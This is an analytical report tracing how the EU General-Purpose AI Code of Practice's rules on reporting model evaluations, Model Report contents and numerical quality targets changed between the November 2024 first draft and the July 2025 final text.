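# How reporting duties on AI evaluations changed across the drafts of the EU Code of Practice, November 2024 to July 2025

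## The Code, its legal basis and its four versions

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for all providers, meaning any company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The third, on safety and security, is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

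Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it in four versions between 14 November 2024 and 10 July 2025. Much of the safety and security chapter deals with model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They include benchmarks with fixed questions, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour) and human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task). Between versions, the drafters changed what a provider had to report about these tests, to whom and when, and whether outsiders had to carry out some of them. They had room to do so because the Act contains little on these points.

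### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
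- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

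Of the four duties, only the one on incidents requires providers to report. Providers must document their adversarial testing, but Article 55 does not require them to send the results to anyone, publish them, or bring in an external evaluator (a qualified tester independent of the company). Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Only the Code could therefore require providers to hand over a full report unprompted around the time of market placement (when a provider first makes a model available in the EU).

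The legislators left so much open partly because the rules on general-purpose models were added late. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 contained none. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament each drafted some, but neither proposed codes of practice. A year later, in an informal paper, France, Germany and Italy opposed untested norms for such models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Codes of practice then entered the Act during the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The three governments probably influenced this, but the talks left no public record.

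There was also a practical reason for a code. EU product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, and these take time. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) expected the standards to be a few years away. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the Code in its preamble as a bridge until standards exist.

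Article 56 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for drawing up a code. A code must cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including how providers assess, manage and document systemic risks, in proportion to those risks. The AI Office must aim to have participants report regularly on how they implement their commitments and what the outcomes are, and reporting commitments must reflect differences in size and capacity between companies. Article 56 also mentions key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure whether a participant has met a commitment, but only "as appropriate", and the drafters later removed them from the Code.

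Under the same article, the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the scrutiny of a committee of member states. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore could not assume they would avoid detailed rules if the code failed.

A provider that signs the Code can use its adherence to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promised signatories a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty than other providers. The Commission has also announced that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate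 means and can expect more requests for information. However, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard has a stronger effect, because a provider that follows one gets a legal presumption of conformity.

### The Chairs and the drafting rounds

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs (together, "the Chairs"). They worked in four groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the rules on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the group on technical mitigation, and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake the group on governance. Each of these three groups had two vice-chairs, so nine people were responsible for the safety and security part.

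The Chairs were unpaid and had to be free of financial interests. The AI Office organised the consultations and gave legal advice. Unlike the committees that write European standards, the Chairs did not have to reach consensus, and they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed. They also signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The reasons for a particular change therefore mostly have to be inferred from the texts, the explanations the Chairs printed in them, and what outside parties had asked for.

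Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. They came from AI companies, other businesses, civil society, universities and rightsholders' organisations. Later Commission statements also put participation at around 1,000, although Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round.

The move from the first draft to the second shows how a drafting round worked. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gives the meeting dates, and its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives the numbers of submissions.

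1. On 14 November 2024 the Commission published the first draft. The Chairs had based it on a public consultation, which closed in September with 427 submissions, and on a workshop with providers.
2. The four working groups discussed the draft between 18 and 21 November, and a plenary of all participants followed on 22 November.
3. Participants had until noon on 28 November to send written comments. This survey brought in 354 submissions.
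4. The Chairs held further workshops with providers, a channel reserved for the companies, and met representatives of the member states and of the European Parliament.
5. On 19 December the Commission published the second draft, and a new survey opened that ran until 15 January 2025.

The second draft appeared only three weeks after comments closed. The Chairs said in their opening statement that they had used the time mainly to clarify, add essential detail and refine their approach to proportionality. They warned that new elements might not last, and that they might simply not have addressed the unchanged ones yet. The fact that a clause from the first draft remained in the second is therefore weak evidence that anyone had decided to keep it.

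The later rounds were longer, with 82 days between the second and third drafts and 121 days between the third draft and the final text. Written feedback on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Chairs planned more discussions after that with working groups, providers and member states, as well as workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models. The Commission published no draft between the third and the final text, so outsiders cannot see when in those four months a clause changed.

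### Four versions and their vocabulary

Two documents appear in all four versions. The Safety and Security Framework (the Framework) is a provider's standing policy, set in advance, for assessing and reducing systemic risk across all its models. The Model Report describes the risks, evaluations and safeguards of a single model.

The Framework kept its name throughout. The Model Report was at first called the "Safety and Security Report", and the second draft added the word "Model". The terms for external evaluators changed more often, which makes those clauses harder to trace.

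| Version | Date | Safety and security commitments | Name of the Model Report | Name for external evaluators or their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 17 (called "Measures", numbered 6 to 22) | Safety and Security Report | Independent expert assessments |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 19 (numbered 3 to 21) | Safety and Security Model Report | External risk assessment |
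| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 16 | Safety and Security Model Report | Independent external assessors |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 | Safety and Security Model Report | Independent external evaluators |

The falling number of commitments is a poor guide to how much the Code demands, because some provisions moved to appendices. One has to compare the wording to find out whether a duty became lighter. The first two drafts included the taxonomy, a list of the systemic risks that providers must consider, as a numbered item among the commitments, and the third moved it to an appendix. External evaluation had its own commitment in the third draft, but the final text puts the rules on it in an appendix on model evaluations. The level below the commitments also changed. The first draft divided its Measures into Sub-Measures, while the later versions divide commitments into measures. Marcelin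 and Apraxine count 40 measures across the three chapters of the final text.

Article 56 set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for finishing the code. In March the Commission still expected the final text in May. The final text appeared on 10 July, 69 days after the deadline and 23 days before the providers' legal duties began.

### Legal status in late 2026

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, in which each member state has a representative, published positive assessments of the Code's adequacy. Twenty-six companies signed in the first weeks, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce them for the first year, and for models on the market before 2 August 2025 it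 cannot enforce them until August 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act refers to an "approved" code without explaining which of two procedures counts as approval. The original Act provided for an adequacy assessment by the AI Office and the Board, and separately allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission took the view that an adequacy assessment is enough for signatories to rely on a code. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, then replaced the paragraph that set out both procedures. The Commission now makes the assessment itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the new wording no longer provides for general validity. The amendment did not change the Code's commitments.

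Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations under Article 55.

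By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. An open letter from several civil society groups that month urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, up to fining companies and removing models from the market.

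Officials still interpret and signatories still apply the commitments of July 2025. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) offers guidance on Commitment 8. This commitment requires a provider to decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, and to describe this allocation in its Framework. The Code is due for review at least every two years, so the first review would be due by the summer of 2027.

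## How much detail on methods and results the Model Report had to contain

All four versions of the Code required the Model Report to cover evaluation methods as well as results, because a result is hard to interpret unless readers know how the provider obtained it. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, for example, may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that the testers prompted it poorly or stopped too early. Between versions, the Chairs changed how much a provider had to explain and who should be able to judge the explanation.

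### Independent assessment in the first draft

In the first draft, Measure 13 set out what the report had to contain. A provider had to give the results of its risk assessment before and after mitigations, which are safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its outputs. It also had to report how effective its safety mitigations were, and how well its security mitigations protected the model against theft. Sub-Measure 13.7 also required the results of a review of all this. The provider could do this review itself, but at higher levels of severity the reviewers had to be external.

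Sub-Measure 13.6 required "sufficient scientific detail to allow for the independent assessment of the methods". Under Sub-Measure 10.9, a provider sharing evaluation results with the AI Office or the public had to use a transparent and easily comparable format and state the uncertainty of the results and the limitations of the methods. This rule also applied to Model Reports, because providers had to send them to the AI Office.

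These clauses were ambitious, but the draft did not list what a description of methods must include or provide a template for the comparable format. Sub-Measure 13.1 required the level of detail to be proportional to the severity of the risks, and providers defined the severity tiers themselves.

### Assessment by the AI Office in the second draft

Five weeks later, the European Commission published the Chairs' second draft, which changed the standard. Measure 5.1 required a level of detail that was proportionate to the highest risk tier the model had reached or was expected by the provider to reach, and that would "allow for AI Office assessment" of the methods.

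The change is smaller than it seems in one respect, because the first draft had already named the AI Office as an example of an independent expert tester. Assessment by the regulator was therefore always one form of independent assessment. But the first draft also expected that experts outside the regulator might review the report, and it required providers to publish the report with redactions. A report that met the earlier standard would have let any competent reader judge the methods.

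A report written only for the AI Office can contain less detail, because the AI Office has the power to request documents and test the model, while an outside scientist has only the text. The new standard also depends on the staff and expertise of one office, whereas scientists have some shared idea of what a methods section should contain. If outsiders cannot judge the methods, they also cannot tell whether the AI Office judged them well.

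The new clause did add one duty, requiring providers to explain in the report why its level of detail was adequate. Under the draft, for example, a shorter report might be justified if the model was well behind the state of the art and similar to models already on the EU market.

The Chairs gave no reason for changing the standard. Their note on Commitment 5 explains the report's new name and the removal of a different clause. The list of contents also no longer included the review of results. Under Measure 10.3, providers would still aim to have key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a submission to a major machine-learning conference or journal, but they did not have to report on that review. Nothing in Commitment 5 or Commitment 10, which covers collecting evidence, replaced the comparable format.

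Other duties were new or firmer. Measure 5.2 kept the comparison of risk with and without mitigations, and Measure 10.3 kept the duty to report uncertainty and limitations. Measure 5.2 also required providers to document and explain deviations from rigour, meaning evaluations that fell short of the Code's scientific standard. In the first draft, the Chairs had left open when a provider might depart from the gold standard, for example in early exploratory research. They now allowed such departures where appropriate, if the provider disclosed them. A proposed KPI would have measured how many of these disclosures included a detailed technical description and an assessment of the effect on the results. In its rule on deviations, Measure 5.2 refers to a "Measure 9.3" that does not exist. The Chairs evidently meant 10.3, and they had said themselves that they had not yet made the parts fit together.

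Measure 5.5 extended the report beyond the risks of the model it covered. It required high-level details of any algorithmic or other improvements that would help the AI Office understand significant changes in the risk landscape. For example, if a new training method produces dangerous capabilities with far less computation, other developers may soon achieve them too, including some whose models fall below the Act's computation threshold.

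### A weaker standard and a longer list in the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and the other Chairs, lowered the general standard again. Under Measure II.8.1, the report had to let the AI Office "understand how a Signatory has implemented" its measures for assessing and reducing risk. This was a lower standard because a reader can understand how a company carried out a procedure without being able to judge whether the procedure was sound. The provider still had to justify the report's level of detail. The Chairs again did not explain the new wording.

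Measure II.8.3, however, contained much the longest list of explanations in any version. The Chairs had removed the KPIs and stated that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and the list bears this out. For every evaluation that it used to assess a systemic risk, a provider had to describe its elicitation work, which means the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full abilities through better prompts, extra training or added tools. It also had to explain how the evaluation took account of the AI systems that would use the model. Providers other than small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) had to go further and explain for each evaluation:

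- why it counted as state of the art;
- its internal validity (whether the result is accurate within the test), its external validity (whether the result holds outside the test) and its reproducibility;
- how far it covered the expected contexts of use and the model's modalities, such as text, images or actions on a computer.

The rules on uncertainty and rigour also became stricter. The report had to explain the limitations of the evaluation methods and the uncertainty in the results. If a provider had accepted less rigour, it had to give its reasons and state the consequences for the evaluation. The second draft had allowed such deviations "where appropriate", but Measure II.4.5 of the third draft allowed them only where preliminary and exploratory research made them necessary.

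The list is long, but it mentions results only for exploratory research and open-ended red-teaming. For ordinary evaluations, the duty to report results rested on the general wording of Commitment II.8, under which the report documents "the results of systemic risk assessment and mitigation". A provider might have argued that this required only an overall estimate of each risk, not the scores behind it.

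One duty became plainly weaker, because providers now had to compare the risk with and without mitigations only "as appropriate". The Chairs explained this change by citing feedback that removing a mitigation is not always appropriate, for instance when it is a security measure or an alignment technique built into the first stage of training. That objection is fair for those cases, but the qualification applied to all mitigations, including output filters that a provider can switch off for a test.

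The clause on algorithmic improvements became Measure II.8.5. It now covered all relevant high-level information, but only about improvements specific to the model compared with others on the market.

### Results and samples in the final text

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, dropped the general standard of detail. Commitment 7, which now governs the Model Report, has no equivalent of the earlier clauses on what the AI Office must be able to assess or understand. Proportionality moved to a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, and a provider no longer has to justify its level of detail in the report. SMEs and small mid-cap enterprises, the next size up, may give less detail to the extent that their limited capacity requires it.

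Measure 7.3 has a list instead of a standard. A provider must describe the results of its risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", including the listed items. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the provider must also report anything else needed to understand a result.

The list closes the gap in the third draft. It requires all model evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The provider must describe how it conducted and scored these evaluations, what tests and tasks they involved, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human baselines (where applicable), across model versions and across test settings.

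Measure 7.3 of the final text requires providers to include at least five random samples of model inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, "to facilitate independent interpretation" of the results. A sample can be a single answer or a trajectory, the record of the steps a model took while working on a task. Providers must also include any particular trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample.

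None of the three drafts includes this demand in its clauses on what the Model Report must contain, so it was added between the third draft of 11 March 2025 and the final Code of 10 July 2025. The second and third drafts only permitted providers to share evaluation inputs and outputs with others in the field, such as other developers. The Chairs stressed in March that they did not want to mandate this, because sharing such data is often disadvantageous. The third draft mentioned releasing evaluation data to the AI Office, but as one of several ways to show that an evaluation was reproducible.

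Samples let a reader check the provider's interpretation against the model's behaviour. A score of zero may mean that the model could not do the task, that it refused, or that a software fault cut it off, and the outputs often show which. Random selection also stops the provider from choosing only favourable examples. But five samples can miss less common faults. If a fault affects half of all outputs, five random samples will include at least one case 97 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of the time if it affects one output in ten. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rarer fault. The right to request more is therefore important, but the AI Office will use it only if it already suspects a problem.

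The final text names independent interpretation of the results as a purpose, whereas the second and third drafts had set their standard of detail by what the AI Office could assess or understand. However, the samples go to the AI Office, and providers' published summary needs only high-level descriptions of results. In practice, the regulator gets a better basis for its own judgement, but outside scientists do not regain what the first draft offered them.

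The final Code also dropped several explanations that the third draft would have required in every Model Report. Appendix 3 still requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, but Commitment 7 does not require a provider to demonstrate this for each evaluation. Some of the dropped information is now available to the AI Office only on request, from the detailed description of evaluations that Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep.

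The duty to report uncertainty also shrank. The only explicit clause on it in Measure 7.3 covers uncertainty about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. Providers must report uncertainty about the evaluations themselves only indirectly, by giving details of the safety margin, the allowance they make for error when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. This margin must take account of problems such as weak elicitation.

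The Code no longer permits deviations from rigour, and it no longer requires providers to explain them. Appendix 3 requires rigour throughout the full risk assessment that a provider must complete before placing a model on the market, and exempts only the lighter tests that providers run at intervals during a model's life. Evaluations will still fall short at times, and a provider that admits this now risks admitting a breach of the Code, whereas under the second draft it would have been following the rules. The stricter rule may therefore make reports less candid.

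The reporting requirements on mitigations kept more of their detail. Providers must again compare risks, without the qualifier "as appropriate", but the comparison is now between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk "with the model fully elicited". This probably meets the objection to the second draft, since a provider can elicit a model's full capabilities without undoing every safeguard built into its training. Appendix 3 also requires tests of whether safety mitigations withstand attack, and the relevant results belong in the report. For security, the provider describes its measures and how they meet its stated goal, and attaches any available reports from outside security reviews.

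Measure 7.5 widened the clause on algorithmic improvements to cover any material change in the risk landscape that results from the model. Its examples include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency, techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites, and models whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow. A further clause requires an outline of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months. The third draft placed similar information about planned models in a separate assessment of the Framework.

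### A biological-weapons uplift study under each version

All four versions list human uplift studies among the evaluation methods. Suppose a company asks 60 people with some training in biology to each write a plan for one step in making a biological weapon. Twenty have only internet search, 20 also have a version of the model without safeguards, and 20 have internet search and the version intended for release. Experts mark the plans out of 100, and the group averages are 41, 52 and 43, respectively.

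The model without safeguards appears to add 11 points. With so few participants, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 23 points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. The company's statisticians had recommended about 50 people per group, but the company could not recruit that many in time.

Under the first draft, the company would have reported the averages for both versions of the model, because these show the risk before and after mitigations. It would have stated the confidence interval and that the sample was small, in a form that readers could compare with other companies' studies. It would also have needed to give enough information for an outside expert to judge the recruitment, task, marking and statistics. If the company had placed biological weapons in a high severity tier, it would also have had to include the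 results of an external review.

The second draft would have required the same averages and a statement of uncertainty. The company would also have had to present the shortage of participants as a deviation from rigour and explain it. It could have described its methods to the AI Office alone and would not have had to report a review.

The company's account would have been longest under the third draft. The company would have reported that slow recruitment kept the sample small and that, as a result, the interval includes zero. It would have explained how it elicited the model's abilities, whether another team could repeat the study, and whether much can be learned about real attackers from plans written by volunteers. It would have kept the comparison between the two versions of the model, since it had tested both and could hardly call the comparison inappropriate. It is doubtful whether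 the small sample was permissible, because a study that informs a release decision is not preliminary research.

Under the final text, the company must report all three averages and describe the task, the marking and the elicitation. The group with internet search alone serves as the human baseline. The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the participants' exchanges with the model, and any exchange that materially informs understanding of the risk. The AI Office could use these to see, for example, whether participants got round the release version's refusals. The samples could contain dangerous information, but the company may redact them only where national security law requires it.

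The final text does not mention the confidence interval, but leaving it out would be hard to defend because a reader cannot understand the 11 points without it. The company also does not have to explain why it tested only 20 people per group. However, the glossary lists a large enough sample as one way to show internal validity, so the company would have to repeat the study with more people or argue that other evidence makes up for the small sample.

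### Verdict on each element

The verdicts compare the final text with the version in which each element first appeared.

| Element | First appeared in | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail on methods | First draft | Softened | A list of items replaced the test of independent assessment |
| Evaluation results | First draft | Strengthened | Providers must report all relevant results, with comparisons |
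| Risk with and without mitigations | First draft | Kept | Optional in some cases in the third draft, compulsory again in the final text |
| Effectiveness of safety mitigations | First draft | Kept | The report must include relevant test results |
| Effectiveness of security mitigations | First draft | Softened | A description and any available outside reviews are enough |
| Review of the results | First draft | Cut | Absent from the report's contents since the second draft |
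| Comparable format | First draft | Cut | No successor in the later contents clauses |
| Uncertainty and limitations of evaluations | First draft | Softened | Now covered only indirectly, mainly through the safety margin |
| Explained deviations from rigour | Second draft | Cut | Disappeared together with the permission to deviate |
| Algorithmic improvements | Second draft | Strengthened | Now part of a wider duty on changes in the risk landscape |
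| Validity and reproducibility of each evaluation | Third draft | Softened | Still required of the evaluation, but no longer explained in the report |
| Samples of inputs and outputs | Final text | Strengthened | New duty, with at least five random samples per relevant evaluation |

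## Numerical targets for the quality of evaluations

In the second draft, the Chairs tried to use percentages to measure how good evaluations had to be. The clauses on evaluation quality were separate from those on the Model Report, which set out what a provider had to disclose about its evaluations.

The first draft required providers to use methods with "high scientific rigour" to identify and assess systemic risks, according to *EU's draft AI code* by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The Chairs asked participants how to define rigour. They had not yet proposed any key performance indicators (KPIs), and wrote in the opening statement of the draft, published by the European Commission, that they were still deliberating on them. The final version would contain KPIs "where relevant", according to the European Office of Cyprus' announcement, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code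 of Practice published*.

### The definition of rigour

Measure 10.3 of the European Commission's second draft defined a rigorous evaluation as one with high internal and external validity and "appropriate levels of reproducibility and portability". Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into 40 simulated computer networks, and the model succeeds in 12, or 30 percent.

- Internal validity means that the result is true within the test. The 30 percent would lack it if the model had seen the solutions during training, or if a software bug had ended some attempts early. The draft's suggested evidence included large samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of the outputs.
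- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. A model that breaks into small, undefended networks may fail against a bank whose security staff are watching. A provider could support external validity by involving experts in the field, by using questions that it had kept out of development, or by recording how the test differed from real conditions.
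- Reproducibility means that another team gets a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions. A second team that measured 28 percent would support the company's figure, while one that measured 5 percent would cast doubt on it.
- Portability means that other researchers can easily set up the test themselves, for instance on a different company's model. If the test runs only on the company's internal software, visiting researchers might reproduce the result there but could not take the test home.

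Providers also had to aim for the standards of peer review in machine learning and in the natural and social sciences.

Measure 10.2 separately required evaluations to be state of the art, since a rigorous test can still be out of date. The Chairs defined state-of-the-art evaluations as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. This excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models score too high to be told apart, and any method that the AI Office had listed as insufficiently rigorous.

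### The targets in the second draft

In the second draft, key performance indicators (KPIs) were the lowest of three levels, below commitments and measures. The Chairs labelled each KPI "potential", called them all preliminary and asked for comments. They then expected the final Code to contain more detailed KPIs.

The table applies the main targets to a Model Report with 20 evaluations, eight for the highest risk tier and 12 for lower tiers.

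| What the KPI counted | Target | Evaluations needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | 15 of 20 |
| Highest-tier evaluations that someone had reproduced | 50% | 4 of 8 |
| Fully portable evaluations | 25% (0% for SMEs) | 5 of 20 |
| Evaluations with uncertainty reported | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| State-of-the-art evaluations, highest tier | 80% | 7 of 8 |
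| State-of-the-art evaluations, lower tiers | 50% | 6 of 12 |
| Evaluations that allowed some forecasting of later models | 10% | 2 of 20 |

Two further KPIs compared the engineering hours a company spent on elicitation with the hours spent on its largest internal non-safety project. The target was 75 percent for evaluations of the highest tier and 33 percent for the rest. If the comparison project had taken 4,000 hours, the company would have needed 3,000 hours for the highest tier. However, the KPI did not make clear whether those 3,000 hours covered all eight evaluations together or were an average for each, for a total of 24,000. It was also unclear whether to count all the work on the other project or only the elicitation work within it. Measure 10.4 suggests counting only the elicitation work, because it required companies to roughly match "the elicitation efforts spent on their leading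 non-safety research projects".

The remaining evaluation KPIs covered a wide range of activities:

- The Model Report had to compare the risk with and without mitigations for 100 percent of the identified risks. The KPI on explaining deviations from rigour had no target figure.
- Providers had to re-run all evaluations relevant to the highest tier every six months, and half of those relevant to lower tiers.
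- For the highest tier, they had to use an average of two kinds of evidence that did not depend on the model, such as literature reviews or records of past incidents.
- They had to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research.
- They had to share guidance on good practice with 10 other parties, and three new evaluation tools with at least five other providers or evaluators.
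- After release, they had to monitor 75 percent of highest-tier risks in at least three ways and 50 percent of lower-tier risks in at least one. Half of their licensees had to report usable evidence on the highest tiers.

SMEs had targets of zero for exploratory research and sharing. The draft also had KPIs on access for external evaluators and on publication dates.

### The Chairs' reasons for removing the KPIs

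The second draft received 336 written submissions. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs removed every key performance indicator (KPI) and told readers not to expect any in the final text.

In their notes on the individual measures, the Chairs wrote that the KPIs on validity, reproduction, portability, uncertainty and state-of-the-art methods were "vulnerable to specification gaming". In AI research, this term describes a system that satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. The Chairs gave the same reason for dropping the KPIs on model-independent evidence, exploratory research, sharing and monitoring. They added that the sharing targets might have created perverse incentives and that the monitoring targets were inflexible. They wrote that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would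 not have been enough in any case. They replaced the six-monthly re-runs with more flexible triggers to avoid unnecessary work. They gave no separate reason for dropping the KPI on forecasting.

The example with 20 evaluations shows that the worry about gaming was justified. Suppose only 12 of the 20, or 60 percent, were valid. The company could add 12 simple, sound tests of minor risks and reach 24 out of 32, or 75 percent, without fixing any of the faulty evaluations. It could also reach 75 percent by leaving four of the eight faulty evaluations out of the report, which would make 12 out of 16 valid. Because providers defined their own risk tiers, a company could also define the highest tier narrowly so that fewer evaluations faced the stricter targets.

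The Chairs recognised this danger before they proposed the KPIs. In the second draft's drafting principles, they called for KPIs that would resist circumvention and for avoiding unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". In the third draft, the Chairs applied that principle to their own proposal.

Companies may have influenced the decision. The Chairs cited stakeholder feedback when they dropped the six-monthly re-runs and when they relaxed the comparison of risk with and without mitigations, but not in their notes on the KPIs under Commitment 10, which included those on validity, reproduction and elicitation. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, many stakeholders, particularly providers, objected to a different part of the second draft, the regular assessments of whether a provider had followed its Framework. They feared paperwork without a matching gain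 in safety and preferred assessments after material changes to assessments at fixed intervals. The same objection would apply to six-monthly re-runs.

Public comment on the third draft mostly noted the removal of the KPIs without debating it. The British technology trade association techUK (2025) listed it among the major changes from the second draft. A summary by the legal publisher LexisNexis (2025) described a shift from prescriptive rules to expectations about results, which gave providers more room in how they met the Code's safety aims. That description fits the removal of the engineering-hours KPIs, which prescribed an input, but it fits the removal of the KPI on reproduced evaluations less well, because a successful reproduction is itself a result.

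Some of the targets also remained as ordinary text. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes, in discussing the copyright part of the Code, that the Chairs had moved some KPIs into the measures themselves. In the safety part, the third draft also kept the duty to report uncertainty in every case, which amounts to the KPI's target of 100 percent.

### Whether the targets would have helped

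The objection about gaming is strongest for the KPI on validity, because validity is a matter of judgement and providers would have been judging their own evaluations. If one company reported 75 percent and another 90 percent, the second might only have applied a looser standard. Whether an evaluation is "state of the art" is also a matter of judgement, so the same problem arises there.

Other targets needed much less judgement. Anyone can check whether a report states the uncertainty of each result. A provider could meet that target with a meaningless error range, but readers could see the range and question it. Whether another team has reproduced an evaluation is also largely a matter of fact. That KPI did not require the second team to be independent of the provider, but the Chairs could have fixed this by adding a few words. They removed all four KPIs under Measure 10.3 for the same reason,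 although that reason fits these two poorly.

The percentages also had a drawback for the regulator, because they set an acceptable level of failure. In the example, five of the 20 evaluations could be invalid, and all five could be among the eight on the most dangerous capabilities. Without the target, every evaluation in a full risk assessment must be rigorous, and a single faulty one can put the provider in breach.

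Proving the breach is harder under the final text, however. A company that counted 14 valid evaluations would have missed the second draft's target by its own figures. Under the final text, the AI Office has to pick out an evaluation and show that its result is not "as accurate as scientifically possible", the glossary's definition of internal validity. The glossary gives only examples of signs of validity, so a company can reply that it demonstrated validity in another way. The AI Office can use the random samples of inputs and outputs it receives as evidence, and under Measure 10.1 it can ask a provider to justify its choice of a particular state-of-the-art method. But it needs staff who can argue about experimental design, and they have to make that argument case by case.

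Comparing companies is also harder without figures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers' reported practices with the elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2 of the final Code in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The entries are in words; for example, one entry is that a developer reported flexible limits on how much text its model could use in cyber evaluations. Readers can learn which techniques a company used, but not how much effort it made compared with its competitors. The KPIs would have helped outside readers only if companies had published their figures.

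On balance, the Chairs had good reason to drop the targets for validity and engineering hours, because companies could have met them without improving their evaluations. The reproduction target was worth keeping because it would have led to checks by a second team.

### What remained of the definition

The third draft kept internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Chairs wrote that they dropped portability because the reproducibility criterion and the duty to share evaluation tools already covered it. The final text does not include that duty, and only recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure in a recital, so one of the two reasons for dropping portability no longer holds.

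Measure II.4.5 of the third draft turned the earlier aim of meeting peer-review standards into a requirement. Evaluation results reported to the AI Office had to be at least as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference, or by a journal in the top quarter of its field by impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite it). SMEs that could not meet this standard had to agree on an alternative with the AI Office. The Chairs conceded that existing scientific standards might have flaws but considered them a suitable starting point. The final text by Samwald and colleagues no longer contains this requirement and includes peer review only as one of several ways to show that an evaluation is reproducible.

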